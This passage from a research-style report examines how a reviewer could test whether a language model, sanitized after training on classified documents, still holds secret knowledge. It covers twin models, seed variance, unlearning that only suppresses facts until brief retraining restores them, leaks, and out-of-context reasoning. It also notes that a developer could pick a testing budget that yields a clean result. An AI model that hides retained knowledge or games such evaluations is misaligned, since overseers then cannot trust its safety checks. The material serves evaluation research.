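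Tiwari and colleagues tested base models straight from their original training. They warned that later training could bias the estimate of P(s), and sanitizing is a form of later training. The metric might still help a cleared reviewer choose which passages deserve a proper comparison.

### Which model to use as the baseline

The easiest baseline to obtain is the checkpoint saved just before classified training began. It needs no extra training if somebody kept it, and in the three laboratories' reported trials it was a model that anyone can download. But it does not control for other changes to the model after that point. Training on classified reports also teaches a model ordinary physics, technical vocabulary and the style of a technical answer, and further training of almost any kind tends to improve a model.

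Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much improvement on other material helps a model with a skill it never trained on. They trained chess models only on games without checks, then tested them on the first check in new games. The models ranked the player's actual reply first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for models that had trained on checks. Similar models still gave about half their probability to moves that ignored the check, so the skill was incomplete. A sanitized model might beat its own earlier checkpoint on a sensitive question for the same reason, even if no classified document had touched on the subject. Using the earlier checkpoint as the baseline will therefore tend to overstate residual knowledge.

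Training a twin from scratch on public data alone removes most of that problem but is the most expensive option. Each twin needs as much computation as the original training, and *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a suite of open research models, omitted repeated runs because 25 of them would have cost about $10 million. A laboratory that continued training a public model on classified text has to repeat only the continued training, without the classified text, and both versions then share the same base model.

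A retrained twin does not control for random variation in training or for the effect of whatever replaces the classified documents. If the developer drops the documents, the twin gets less training. If public text replaces them, the rule for choosing that text should be made without input from anyone who knows the secrets. Marosi and Antal matched their models by prediction error on text outside the withheld skill. A reviewer could likewise compare the sanitized model with a twin of equal general ability, even if the two were trained on different amounts of text.

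Another developer's public model requires only a download or a subscription, but it differs from the sanitized model in size, data, methods and date, so the reviewer cannot attribute a gap between them to classified training. It is more useful for showing that public text is enough to answer the questions. If it is no stronger overall but answers them as well as the sanitized model does, public text is evidently enough, assuming its developer had no classified data. If it does worse, the reviewer learns very little. Classified questions would also have to stay on a classified machine, which rules out models that run only on their developer's own computers.

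A further method is available only before classified training starts. To study memorization, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models on data into which they had inserted chosen texts, each a randomly assigned number of times from zero to 256. The texts with zero copies show how the same model does on material it has not seen. A laboratory could likewise withhold a random tenth of its classified reports and, after sanitizing the model, compare its scores on questions about the withheld reports with its scores on questions about the rest. Because both scores come from one model, luck in training affects both. The method works only if the facts in the withheld reports don't recur in the others.

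### Matched models in practice

The nearest real case to an exposed model and its twin comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One trained on unfiltered text, and the others trained on the same text after software had removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models' training repeated a little of their data to reach that total. In some versions, the researchers also replaced removed documents with others that had passed a second filter, so that the share of science stayed about the same.

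They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology, used as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 43%, and four differently filtered models scored 34–37%. When the models had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones scored 24–27%, about the same as guessing. The filtered models' 10 or so points above guessing on the ordinary format are probably due to test-taking skill, because models can often spot a right answer by its form. A twin's score therefore doesn't measure only public knowledge, but the sanitized model gets the same extra points, so subtracting one score from the other should remove most of them.

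Matched models look feasible at this size. Each run took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and building and applying the filters added less than 1% to that. Removing only the intended documents was harder. The stricter filter discarded any document that contained two or more words from a list, which removed 8.4% of the main collection, much of it presumably harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter because they cared most about missing nothing. A reviewer would also worry about removing too much, since a twin that has lost a lot of ordinary science will do badly on nuclear questions and make the sanitized model appear to retain classified knowledge even if it doesn't.

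A classified corpus is easier to leave out of training than a topic, because the documents are marked and stored on separate machines. But random variation between training runs is no easier to control. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, which is unrelated to biology, the unfiltered model scored 47% and the filtered models scored between 47% and 54%. That spread is about as large as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on multiple-choice biology questions. With only one model per setting, we can't tell how much of the spread was due to chance.

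### Five twins and a gap of nine points

To illustrate how a reviewer could allow for luck, suppose a laboratory trains five public-only twins that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines things like the starting weights and the order of the documents. The twins average 62% on a set of sensitive questions, and the sanitized model scores 71%.

| Model | Sensitive questions | Matched public questions | Difference (points) |
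| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twin 1 | 58% | 71% | 13 |
| Twin 2 | 61% | 73% | 12 |
| Twin 3 | 61% | 75% | 14 |
| Twin 4 | 65% | 75% | 10 |
| Twin 5 | 65% | 76% | 11 |
| Average of twins | 62% | 74% | 12 |
| Sanitized model | 71% | 78% | 7 |

The twins' scores on the sensitive questions have a standard deviation of 3 points. To judge whether a sixth model from the same process could easily have scored 71% by luck, the reviewer accounts for chance variation in that one model's score, with a variance of 3², and for error in the average of only five twins, with a variance of 3² ÷ 5. The total variance is 3² × 1.2, so the reviewer divides the 9-point gap by 3 × √1.2, or 3.29, and gets 2.74.

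With five twins, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a t value of 2.78 (Student's t, four degrees of freedom). The gap just misses this threshold, and luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 5.2% of the time. The gap would pass a one-sided test, which requires 2.13, but using that test is legitimate only if the reviewer decided before seeing the result to look just for scores above the twins'.

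The lack of a significant result does not show that the sanitized model is free of classified knowledge. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.1 to 18.1 points, so the data are compatible with a large residue and with none. Given this spread, no gap smaller than 9.1 points could have reached significance. Ten twins would lower that threshold to about 7.1. Even an unlimited number would leave it at 5.9, because the random variation from having only one sanitized model would remain. To lower it further, the laboratory would also have to repeat the classified training and sanitizing.

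The sanitized model may also be better at nuclear subjects in general, so the reviewer gives every model a second set of questions, similar in style and difficulty, whose answers are certainly public. The sanitized model beats the twins by 4 points on this public set, and subtracting that from its 9-point lead on the first set leaves 5. Subtracting model by model, as in the last column, is best because a twin that is lucky on one set tends to be lucky on the other. The five differences have a standard deviation of only 1.58, and 5 ÷ (1.58 × √1.2) is 2.89, which passes.

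The adjustment nearly halved the gap and slightly strengthened the evidence. The difference between 2.74 and 2.89 means little, even though they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the scale, because a percentage point is harder to gain near the top. The public gap accounts for four ninths of the sensitive gap in percentage points, but slightly more than half in log odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

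The subtraction involves a judgment about what counts as residue. If the model learned public physics unusually well from the classified reports, the subtraction removes that improvement, even though the model has it only because of classified training. This seems right if the reviewer is concerned with secrets, but wrong if the reviewer is concerned with any advantage gained from classified files.

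### Twins that differ by seed

The 3-point spread in the example is realistic. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results on standard language tests for language models whose training was continued with five different seeds. The variance in accuracy reached 18.2 on one test, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), which used models with 7 billion weights, sets the rule that an effect should be credited to a change in training data only if it is larger than the effect of changing the seed.

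An error estimate based only on the number of questions, as in opinion polling, leaves out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one recipe with different seeds and found that this variation was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. Answers also vary when the same model retakes the same test, if the software picks words at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 repeats on small sets of maths problems. Averaging over repeats fixes this without new training.

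A model's answers to single questions are much less stable across training runs than its average accuracy. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies of each of five small models, up to 410 million weights, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was mostly consistent, but the copies agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement. If two copies would agree on a quarter of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give different answers to 37.5% of them. One twin's failure to name Harwick is therefore poor evidence that it can't be derived from public text.

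Two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had shown sudden jumps in error during training. A failed run among a reviewer's twins can make the sanitized model look cleaner. If twin 5 in the example had failed and scored 45%, the twins' average would fall to 58% and the gap would grow to 13 points, but the standard deviation would rise to 7.7 and the test statistic would drop from 2.74 to 1.55. The laboratory should discard failed runs by a rule based on general tests, before anyone looks at the nuclear scores.

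### When the sanitized model scores no higher

A sanitized model can also score below its twins and still hold the classified material. In a biology experiment, O'Brien and colleagues took the model trained on unfiltered text and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the unwanted subject. The treated model did worse than the filtered models on multiple-choice biology questions, so a reviewer comparing scores would have passed it. The researchers then trained both kinds of model a little further on ordinary text unrelated to dangerous biology. The treated model quickly recovered its knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve.

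Marosi and Antal saw the same with chess. They trained some models on replies to check, made them unlearn the skill, and compared them with models that had never trained on those replies. After 12 steps of further training that included no replies to check, the unlearned models scored 0.81–0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores of the models that had never had the skill changed by less than 0.03. When training did include replies to check, models that had never learned them needed 5 to 20 times as much data as models that had learned and lost them.

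A reviewer could therefore use relearning speed as a second measure M in the formula, by giving the sanitized model and the twins the same harmless further training and testing them again. A sudden recovery in the sanitized model alone would be strong evidence of residue. The absence of a sudden recovery would be weaker evidence that no residue remains, because the relearning advantage was much smaller, and sometimes missing, in Marosi and Antal's web-text experiments. In those models, however, the removal had not brought the skill down to the level of a model that never had it.

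### Leaked secrets in the public text

The twin is supposed to show what a model can derive from public sources, but some public collections contain secrets. Officials have left classified reports on open shelves, as they did at Los Alamos, and a classified document that reaches the internet can enter the twin's training data unnoticed, so that the twin learns the secret too. If leaked material raised the five twins' score from 62% to 68%, the gap would shrink from 9 points to 3, and the sanitized model would appear to have no residual classified knowledge.

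Wei and colleagues had a harmless version of this problem, since some of the texts they planned to insert might already have been in their collection. They searched for matching documents and removed 7,540, less than 0.002% of the total. A laboratory could search the twin's training text for matches with its classified files in the same way, but the search would miss paraphrases because it depends on shared wording. The search should also cover passages as well as whole documents, because models can learn a subject from short stretches inside otherwise harmless pages, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports for medical text.

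Isolated leaks may have only a limited effect on the twin. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models memorized a sensitive text better when it made up a larger share of their training data. A single leaked report among hundreds of billions of words would therefore leave less trace in the twin than it would in a model trained on a small classified collection. The twin may memorize a leak better if hundreds of websites have copied it.

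Only people or software with access to the secrets can clean the training text, and anyone who compared the cleaned text with the original would see which passages the government considers secret. The laboratory would therefore have to keep both the cleaned text and the twin trained on it classified.

It is unclear whether leaked material should count as non-public. Judge Warren held that a mistaken declassification does not put a document in the public domain, but a commercial model will learn from the document anyway. The laboratory could train some twins on text with the leaks removed and others on text that includes them. The first group would estimate what a model can learn from properly public sources, and the second what any developer's model may already have learned. Comparing the two would show how much the leaks contribute.

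### Facts that appear in both sources

Suppose the local newspaper printed the planning application for the Harwick warehouse, and the secret memo also names Harwick. The twin learns the fact from the newspaper and the sanitized model could have learned it from either, so both answer correctly and the gap is zero. Classified training therefore made no difference to whether the model can answer, but the zero gap doesn't show whether the sanitized model's answer came from the newspaper, the memo, or both.

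By design, counterfactual memorization gives a low score to anything the model would have known anyway. In *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) distinguish exact repetition of a text from factual memorization, where a model restates the content in other words. They note that the source becomes critical in the second case, because it may be wrong or out of date. An error that appears in the memo but not in the newspaper would help a reviewer identify the source. A membership inference test, which looks for statistical signs that a particular text was in the training data, would also help.

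Training more twins would not show whether the model under review learned the answer from the newspaper or the memo. A laboratory could train models on the newspaper alone, the memo alone, both, and neither. If the memo-only model answered correctly, the memo would have been enough to produce the answer, but so would the newspaper, and the model under review was trained on both.

Sometimes the memo overlaps with public rumour and only adds certainty. Suppose rumour names four towns, and the twin gives Harwick, the right answer, a probability of 40% and each of the others 20%, while the sanitized model gives Harwick 97%. If M records only whether the model's most probable answer is right, both models are scored as correct and the gap is zero. If M is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the gap is 57 points. A reviewer with access to the models' probabilities should use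 them, because they would otherwise miss a secret that survives only as confidence in one public rumour.

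## What a model can work out from public text

A public-only twin can give a correct answer that appears in none of its training documents. It may write out intermediate steps that combine facts it recalls, or it may answer at once because training has already combined clues from many documents. Researchers call the second case out-of-context reasoning, because none of the clues is in the prompt, or "context". In that case, a reviewer has no steps to read and no source document to find.

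### Naming a city from its distances

In the best-known demonstration, *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of short statements about places with meaningless labels. One statement put the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney at 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but the statements gave only its distance and direction from other cities.

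One distance places the unknown city only somewhere on a circle, such as the points 16,900 km from Sydney. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first in at most two points, and a third distance normally shows which point is correct. The researchers added errors to the distances, so a model needed many statements to locate the city. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city could not reveal the answer.

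They trained each model on five places at once (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with about 5,000 statements for each place, and repeated the procedure ten times with different labels. Then they asked questions unlike anything in the training. Asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. Asked for the local food, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the right option a probability of 57%. This is a "two-hop" question because the model has to get from the label to the country and then to the food, and here it had to do so without writing the country down.

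A model that answered "Paris" to everything would get some of these questions right. The researchers therefore measured how often the models gave the same answer when asked about a different label, and the models consistently beat that baseline. All five cities are among the best-documented in the world, though, and a small town such as Harwick would presumably be harder.

Anyone with an atlas could have compiled the distances, but the model also added the name of the city, so in Quist's terms its work was more than clerical.

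The other four tasks used chance, arithmetic and logic in place of geography. The outcomes here are for GPT-3.5:

| Task | Training data | What the model had to infer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | Distances and directions between unnamed places and known cities | Which city each label meant | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of labelled coins | Each coin's bias | Low accuracy, but usually a detectable lean towards the right bias |
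| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with random names | A definition of each function | Good on most simple functions, poor on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions, with no names at all | Which two of five functions were in use | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

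In one version of the coin task, models had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Doing so with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each flip was a separate training example. The models' probabilities favored the right coin in 22 of 24 cases, so they had evidently combined evidence from many documents during training.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and its typical error in predicting distances fell from about 280 km to about 180 km. Llama 3, an open model, gave similar results on the parity task. Treutlein and colleagues still called the ability unreliable. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. They had also built special datasets around each hidden fact. Ordinary text is messier, which could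 make such inferences harder, though its variety might help.

They also put up to 200 of the training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions. The model essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks, which suggests that the inference happened during training and not when the question was asked. But they did not let the model reason step by step, so the comparison shows little about what a current reasoning model would do with the same examples.

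A later experiment found narrower success. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested abduction, which means inferring the explanation that best fits some observations. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no examples of their replies. One chatbot, Pangolin, always replied in German, another gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third used words beginning with vowels. The researchers then put sample replies into the conversation and asked the model its name.

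GPT-4o could name Pangolin from the German replies. Neither model reliably named the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o became less likely to name the vowel chatbot after seeing its replies. In a further test, researchers trained models in stages on replies with more and more vowel words. GPT-4o picked up the habit more strongly if it had already trained on the description. The description apparently affected this training even where the model could not use it to name the chatbot.

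So a public-only twin may contain knowledge that no public document states, though experiments of this kind don't show how often this happens. The same process works on secret files. Suppose none of the supermarket chain's memos names Harwick, but forty of them give driving times from the new site to existing shops. A model trained on them might still learn that the site is in Harwick. That would be residual knowledge, even though searching the memos for the town's name would find nothing.

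### Facts that return after deletion

A model can also recover a deleted fact by ordinary deduction. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied this with invented family trees. Suppose a model holds five facts:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
3. Camila's husband is Xavier.
4. Xavier's wife is Camila.
5. Xavier's child is Wyatt.

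The developer wants to remove fact 1. Deleting only that fact isn't enough, because it follows from facts 2 and 3 under one of the researchers' rules: if a woman's husband is also somebody's father, that person is her child. (The rule ignores stepchildren.) Deleting fact 3 as well isn't enough either, because fact 4 implies fact 3. The developer has to delete either facts 1, 3 and 4, which removes the marriage, or facts 1, 2 and 5, which removes the father. Either option hides the secret but also deletes two facts that were not secret.

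Wu and colleagues call the removal deep if the target no longer follows from what remains. In symbols, for a target fact k, a set of known facts K, a set of rules R and a set of deleted facts U, they require that

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where K \ U means the facts left after deletion and Ω means everything that repeated use of the rules can produce from them. They score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the method has deleted, taking whichever set gives the higher score. Deleting only facts 1 and 3 would score two thirds, and the secret would still be deducible. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that survive.

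The test used 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. The researchers trained four models on the facts, then used four common unlearning methods to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. No method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy with any model. The best result at 80% recall was 77% accuracy, so removing one fact about a family damaged nearly a quarter of the rest. Removing a single fact properly could require deleting more than ten. The damage was mostly to other family relationships, while birthplaces and jobs survived better.

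One of the methods easily handled simple deletion, where only the target must be removed. A developer who tests a sanitized model only by asking directly about each secret could therefore get a clean result even if the model can still infer every secret in one step.

The definition is limited because it counts a fact as recoverable if somebody could deduce it, whether or not the model does. Later work moves towards testing the model itself. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses a strong language model as an adversarial judge and accounts for how confident the tested model is in each fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the facts through which a particular model can reconstruct the target, then looks for the set that is easiest to remove and breaks every path. In the family example, that would mean choosing whether to remove the marriage or the father according to the model's confidence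 in each.

Scientific facts form a far larger network than the facts in a family tree, and most of them are public. If a classified fact follows from published ones, a model could still deduce it after every trace of the classified documents was removed. Preventing that would mean deleting public science too, which would reduce the model's general competence somewhat. The sanitized model would then be worse than its twin on that subject, and its users could look up the missing science anyway.

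### What removal can guarantee

In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues took the last point further by dividing knowledge into axioms, which are given, and theorems, which follow from them. In their example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model keeps "cat", and it keeps "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras. If a user then writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

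The researchers call this "ununlearning" and conclude that a developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model's answers must also filter questions and answers. They argue from examples and do not measure how well models recover the unlearned knowledge.

The argument works best for removed names and definitions. A user who can supply the definition of a tiger already knows what a tiger is, and the model adds only what it works out from there. If the definition itself is secret, a user who doesn't have it can't put it in the prompt. But a search tool may fetch a public document that the user didn't know about, so a sanitized model with web access can answer from pages that were never in its training data.

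*UnUnlearning* also gives the formal standard for removing data, which researchers devised for privacy. Removal is exact if the treated model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted documents. That retrained model is the public-only twin, so even perfect sanitizing can only produce a model like the twin, including everything the twin can derive. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warned policymakers as well as researchers about unlearning.

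Requiring that a sanitized model be unable to produce a classified fact is different from requiring that its classified training leave no effect, and meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. Even if every effect of the classified training were removed, the model might still work out the fact from public text. Severely weakening the model on the whole subject could stop it from producing the fact while leaving some effects of the classified training in place.

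### Models that stop at a date

Researchers can test derivability without using any secrets by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it to make a later discovery. If the model succeeds, and no later text got into its training data, the discovery was derivable from what was public at the time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

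In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they knew of, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing it on later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, but have not yet reported a result. They did test it on programming, which the training text could not have covered, by showing it example Python functions and allowing it 100 attempts at each problem. Its only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that shifts each letter forward by five places, for instance, it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. Performance improved with model size, but slowly.

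It is hard to tell how much of this weakness comes from the cutoff date. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The model trained on older text did worse on general knowledge, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Scanning errors probably explain part of the rest. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A failed rediscovery may therefore reflect bad scans, and a reviewer's twin model could fail on nuclear questions for similarly mundane reasons.

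Keeping later text out of the training data has also proved hard. An earlier version of talkie clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-weight version contains some about the United Nations. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the developer started from a separate base model because the standard one "includes some post-1900 data".

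Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, identified one source of such leaks. They trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 and tested it on events from before and after the cut-off. Some library records listed a journal under the date of its first issue, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. The researchers traced the model's answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to these volumes.

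By a strict standard, the best-performing version correctly recalled 6.2% of events from before the cut-off and 0.1% of 1,168 later events, which is about one event. The model recalled few of the earlier events, even though it certainly had the chance to learn them. Later material could therefore be in its training text without showing up in the test. Rediscoveries are also rare. If a date-limited model produced one later discovery in a thousand attempts, a leak rate of one in a thousand would explain it as well as real rediscovery would.

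Developers can also let later knowledge into the model. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers during training, and acknowledge that this inevitably shaped its behaviour. They also found that modern transcription systems tended to insert modern facts into old text. A weapons laboratory would make a similar mistake if it used a model trained on classified data to clean the data for that model's twin or to grade the twin's practice answers.

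Setting the question can also give away part of the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving a system only the observations from before relativity, along with some consistency requirements. Someone who knows where the observations lead has to choose them, and that choice is a hint, similar to the remark that set Howard Morland on the right track. The paper also proposes inventing an artificial world with hidden laws and asking the system to find them. The system could not have learned those laws from existing text, but finding them would not show that a particular real fact is derivable.

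Twins with a series of cut-off dates could show when a fact became derivable. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on scientific papers, patents and web text for every year-end from 2013 to 2025. These are small models that fill in missing words, so they could not answer a reviewer's questions, but the same design would work for larger models. If twins with cut-offs up to 2019 all failed on a question and those from 2020 onwards succeeded, the reviewer would know to search the text of 2020 for a new publication or a leaked document.

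### Discoveries and the errors that come with them

The most direct evidence on later discoveries comes from a scientific study that deliberately varied the training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained two families of open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given activity. They counted a discovery only if the model exactly matched an answer from a test set that postdated the model's knowledge cut-off. Some models made such matches, and made more of them when the training data contained more "monofacts", statements that occur exactly once.

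If 30 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, her next sighting has roughly a 30% chance of being a species new to her. Likewise, if many statements appear only once in a training set, many true statements are probably missing from it. A well-calibrated model, whose confidence matches how often it is right, therefore assigns some probability to statements it has not seen.

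Most unseen statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that a few of them form a frontier, where the training data make a statement plausible without settling it. Let the chance that a frontier statement is true lie between α and β. Then, among the frontier statements a model produces, the expected ratio of true to false lies between

α ÷ (1 − α) and β ÷ (1 − β).

If α and β are both one half, the model makes one discovery for every falsehood. If β is 0.2, it makes at most one discovery for every four falsehoods. Ignoring calibration and sampling errors, the share of the model's output that is discoveries also can't exceed β times the monofact rate. With a monofact rate of 10% and β at 0.5, the limit is 5%.

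Nobody knows α or β for nuclear questions. A reviewer can still look at how often a model is wrong, because in theory, deriving answers from incomplete evidence should produce mistakes along with correct answers. If the twins propose one right answer for every four wrong ones on some type of question, and the sanitized model is right nearly every time, the sanitized model seems to have had better evidence than the public text provides. This comparison doesn't work for facts that follow strictly from public ones, as in the family tree, because a good enough reasoner can derive them without error. It also doesn't work for arbitrary facts such as code names, which no reasoner could derive from public text.

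The monofact result also matters when building a twin, because replacing the classified documents with second copies of public ones lowers the share of statements that occur only once. If the finding holds for general training, a twin built this way will derive somewhat less than it should, and the sanitized model will look worse by comparison.

### Why the baseline moves

A better reasoner will derive more from the same public text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the same distance statements, and successive versions of ChatGPT differed more strikingly on a physics problem. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), the physicist Andrew Strominger and two colleagues could not simplify an extremely complicated formula for a process involving gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. In spring 2025 they gave it to ChatGPT, which "just fumbled", Strominger recalled. By February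 2026 he was calling the latest model "a whole new ballgame".

In November 2026, Uzunoglu and colleagues wrote that, while their project was under way, frontier models had contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and to a result on the equations of fluid flow. These anecdotes don't give a rate of improvement, because they concern different problems with no common scale, and the newer models had also trained on newer text. But they make it hard to argue that what a model could not derive in spring 2025 was still beyond models a year and a half later.

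Comparing the model under review with models of the same size, training date and method that had no classified training shows whether that training made a difference, and later progress does not affect the answer. Whether the model can do anything that public models cannot changes with every release. For example, a 2026 model might retain a trace of a secret that no public model could derive that year. If ordinary models could work out the same fact unaided by 2028, they would score the same as the 2026 model, even though it still held the trace.

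The amount of computation also matters within a single comparison. Suppose a twin finds the answer to a hard question in 2% of attempts and the sanitized model, helped by a trace of the classified data, in 30%. If attempts are independent, a model with success rate p per attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts.

| Attempts | Twin | Sanitized model | Gap (points) |
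| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 28 |
| 10 | 18% | 97% | 79 |
| 100 | 87% | 100% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Both models tend to fail with very few attempts and succeed with very many, so the residue shows up most clearly in between. A developer who wanted a clean result could get one by choosing a suitable budget. Reasoning time has a similar effect, since a model that can write a longer chain of steps has more chances to notice a mistake. A reviewer should test several budgets and report all the results.

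Many attempts are less useful to a person than they appear in the table, because one correct answer among a thousand helps only someone who can recognise it. One can test a computer program by running it, but it is hard to tell whether a proposed location for an unbuilt warehouse is correct.

Tools also change the baseline. A twin with a calculator, a programming environment or a search engine will derive things it would not derive without them, and a search engine also gives it access to material published since training ended. Both models need the same tools and, if they can search, the same frozen copy of the web. A finding that the twin could not derive an answer is therefore valid only for the stated model, date, tools and computing budget.

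If a public-only twin fails to derive a fact in 2026, that failure becomes weaker evidence each year that the fact can't be derived from public text, because models' reasoning improves and more text becomes public. A successful derivation remains evidence that the fact is derivable unless someone later finds a leaked document in the twin's training text.

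## Writing the test and grading it without leaking the answers

When a reviewer compares a sanitized model with a twin trained only on public text, the questions that best separate the two ask for facts that no reasoning from public text could produce. Someone also has to grade the answers, but the rules forbid anyone who knows the correct ones from revealing them, even indirectly.

### Arbitrary and systematic facts

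*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones, a distinction the test writer needs. No rule determines an arbitrary fact, so a reader who has not seen it stated usually can't tell whether it is true. The paper's example is a sentence about a woman eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A systematic fact follows from rules that a model can learn from other cases, so a model can know that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two numbers together.

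A model often guesses when asked for an arbitrary fact it has never seen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that guessed evenly among 365 dates would be right about once in 365 tries. If a sanitized model correctly gave a birthday that had never been public, the odds that it had seen the date in classified training would rise by a factor of up to 365.

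The strength of the evidence from a correct answer depends on the question's format as well as the fact it tests. If the reviewer offers four dates to choose from, a model with no knowledge picks the right one a quarter of the time, so a correct answer can multiply the odds that the model has the knowledge by 4 at most. Five such questions on unrelated facts, all answered correctly, could multiply those odds by up to 1,024.

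Many useful facts are neither wholly arbitrary nor wholly systematic. In Kalai and Vempala's simplest model, all the statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. They also considered a weaker condition, which *Innovation* (2026) describes, where an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. If a question has N possible answers and one is right, a model that has not seen the fact should then give the right answer a probability of at most r ÷ N. The warehouse example shows the range:

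| Question | Possible answers (N) | r | Highest probability without the memo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the project's code name? | 10,000 words | 1 | 0.01% |
| Which town will get the warehouse? | 1,000 towns | 250 | 25% |
| How far is Harwick from the nearest shop? | 100 distances | 100 | 100% |

In the second row, public evidence has narrowed 1,000 towns to four. In the third, anyone with a map can measure the distance, so a correct answer proves nothing. Nobody can calculate r for a real question, but the twin's success rate is an estimate of r ÷ N.

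Some arbitrary facts are widely published. Kalai and Vempala point out that research article titles are arbitrary, yet each tends to appear in many places, so a model has many chances to learn it. The search for leaks in the twin's training text should therefore cover the code names used in the test.

Code names and serial numbers are also easy to find with a text search, so a developer can remove them thoroughly and still leave behind technical results that recur in many reports in different words. A sanitized model that fails every question about code names may still retain those results. A model that reproduces a code name shows a trace of classified training, but the name itself may be useless to an adversary. The information that would help an adversary most is often closer to the systematic end, where a correct answer is only weak evidence of classified training. A test therefore needs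 both kinds of question, and the reviewer should report the two results separately.

### Facts that do not give each other away

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test from facts that nobody can infer from one another. They randomly split the facts into five groups. After unlearning, they trained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning only made the model less likely to use facts it still stores, training on some of them may make it use the rest again, but if unlearning removed the facts, training on four groups should not improve its answers on the fifth.

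Each group had 157 facts. One set contained major events of the twentieth century and their years. After retraining, models that had unlearned facts from their original training reached at least 88% of the score of models that had never unlearned anything on the fifth group, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

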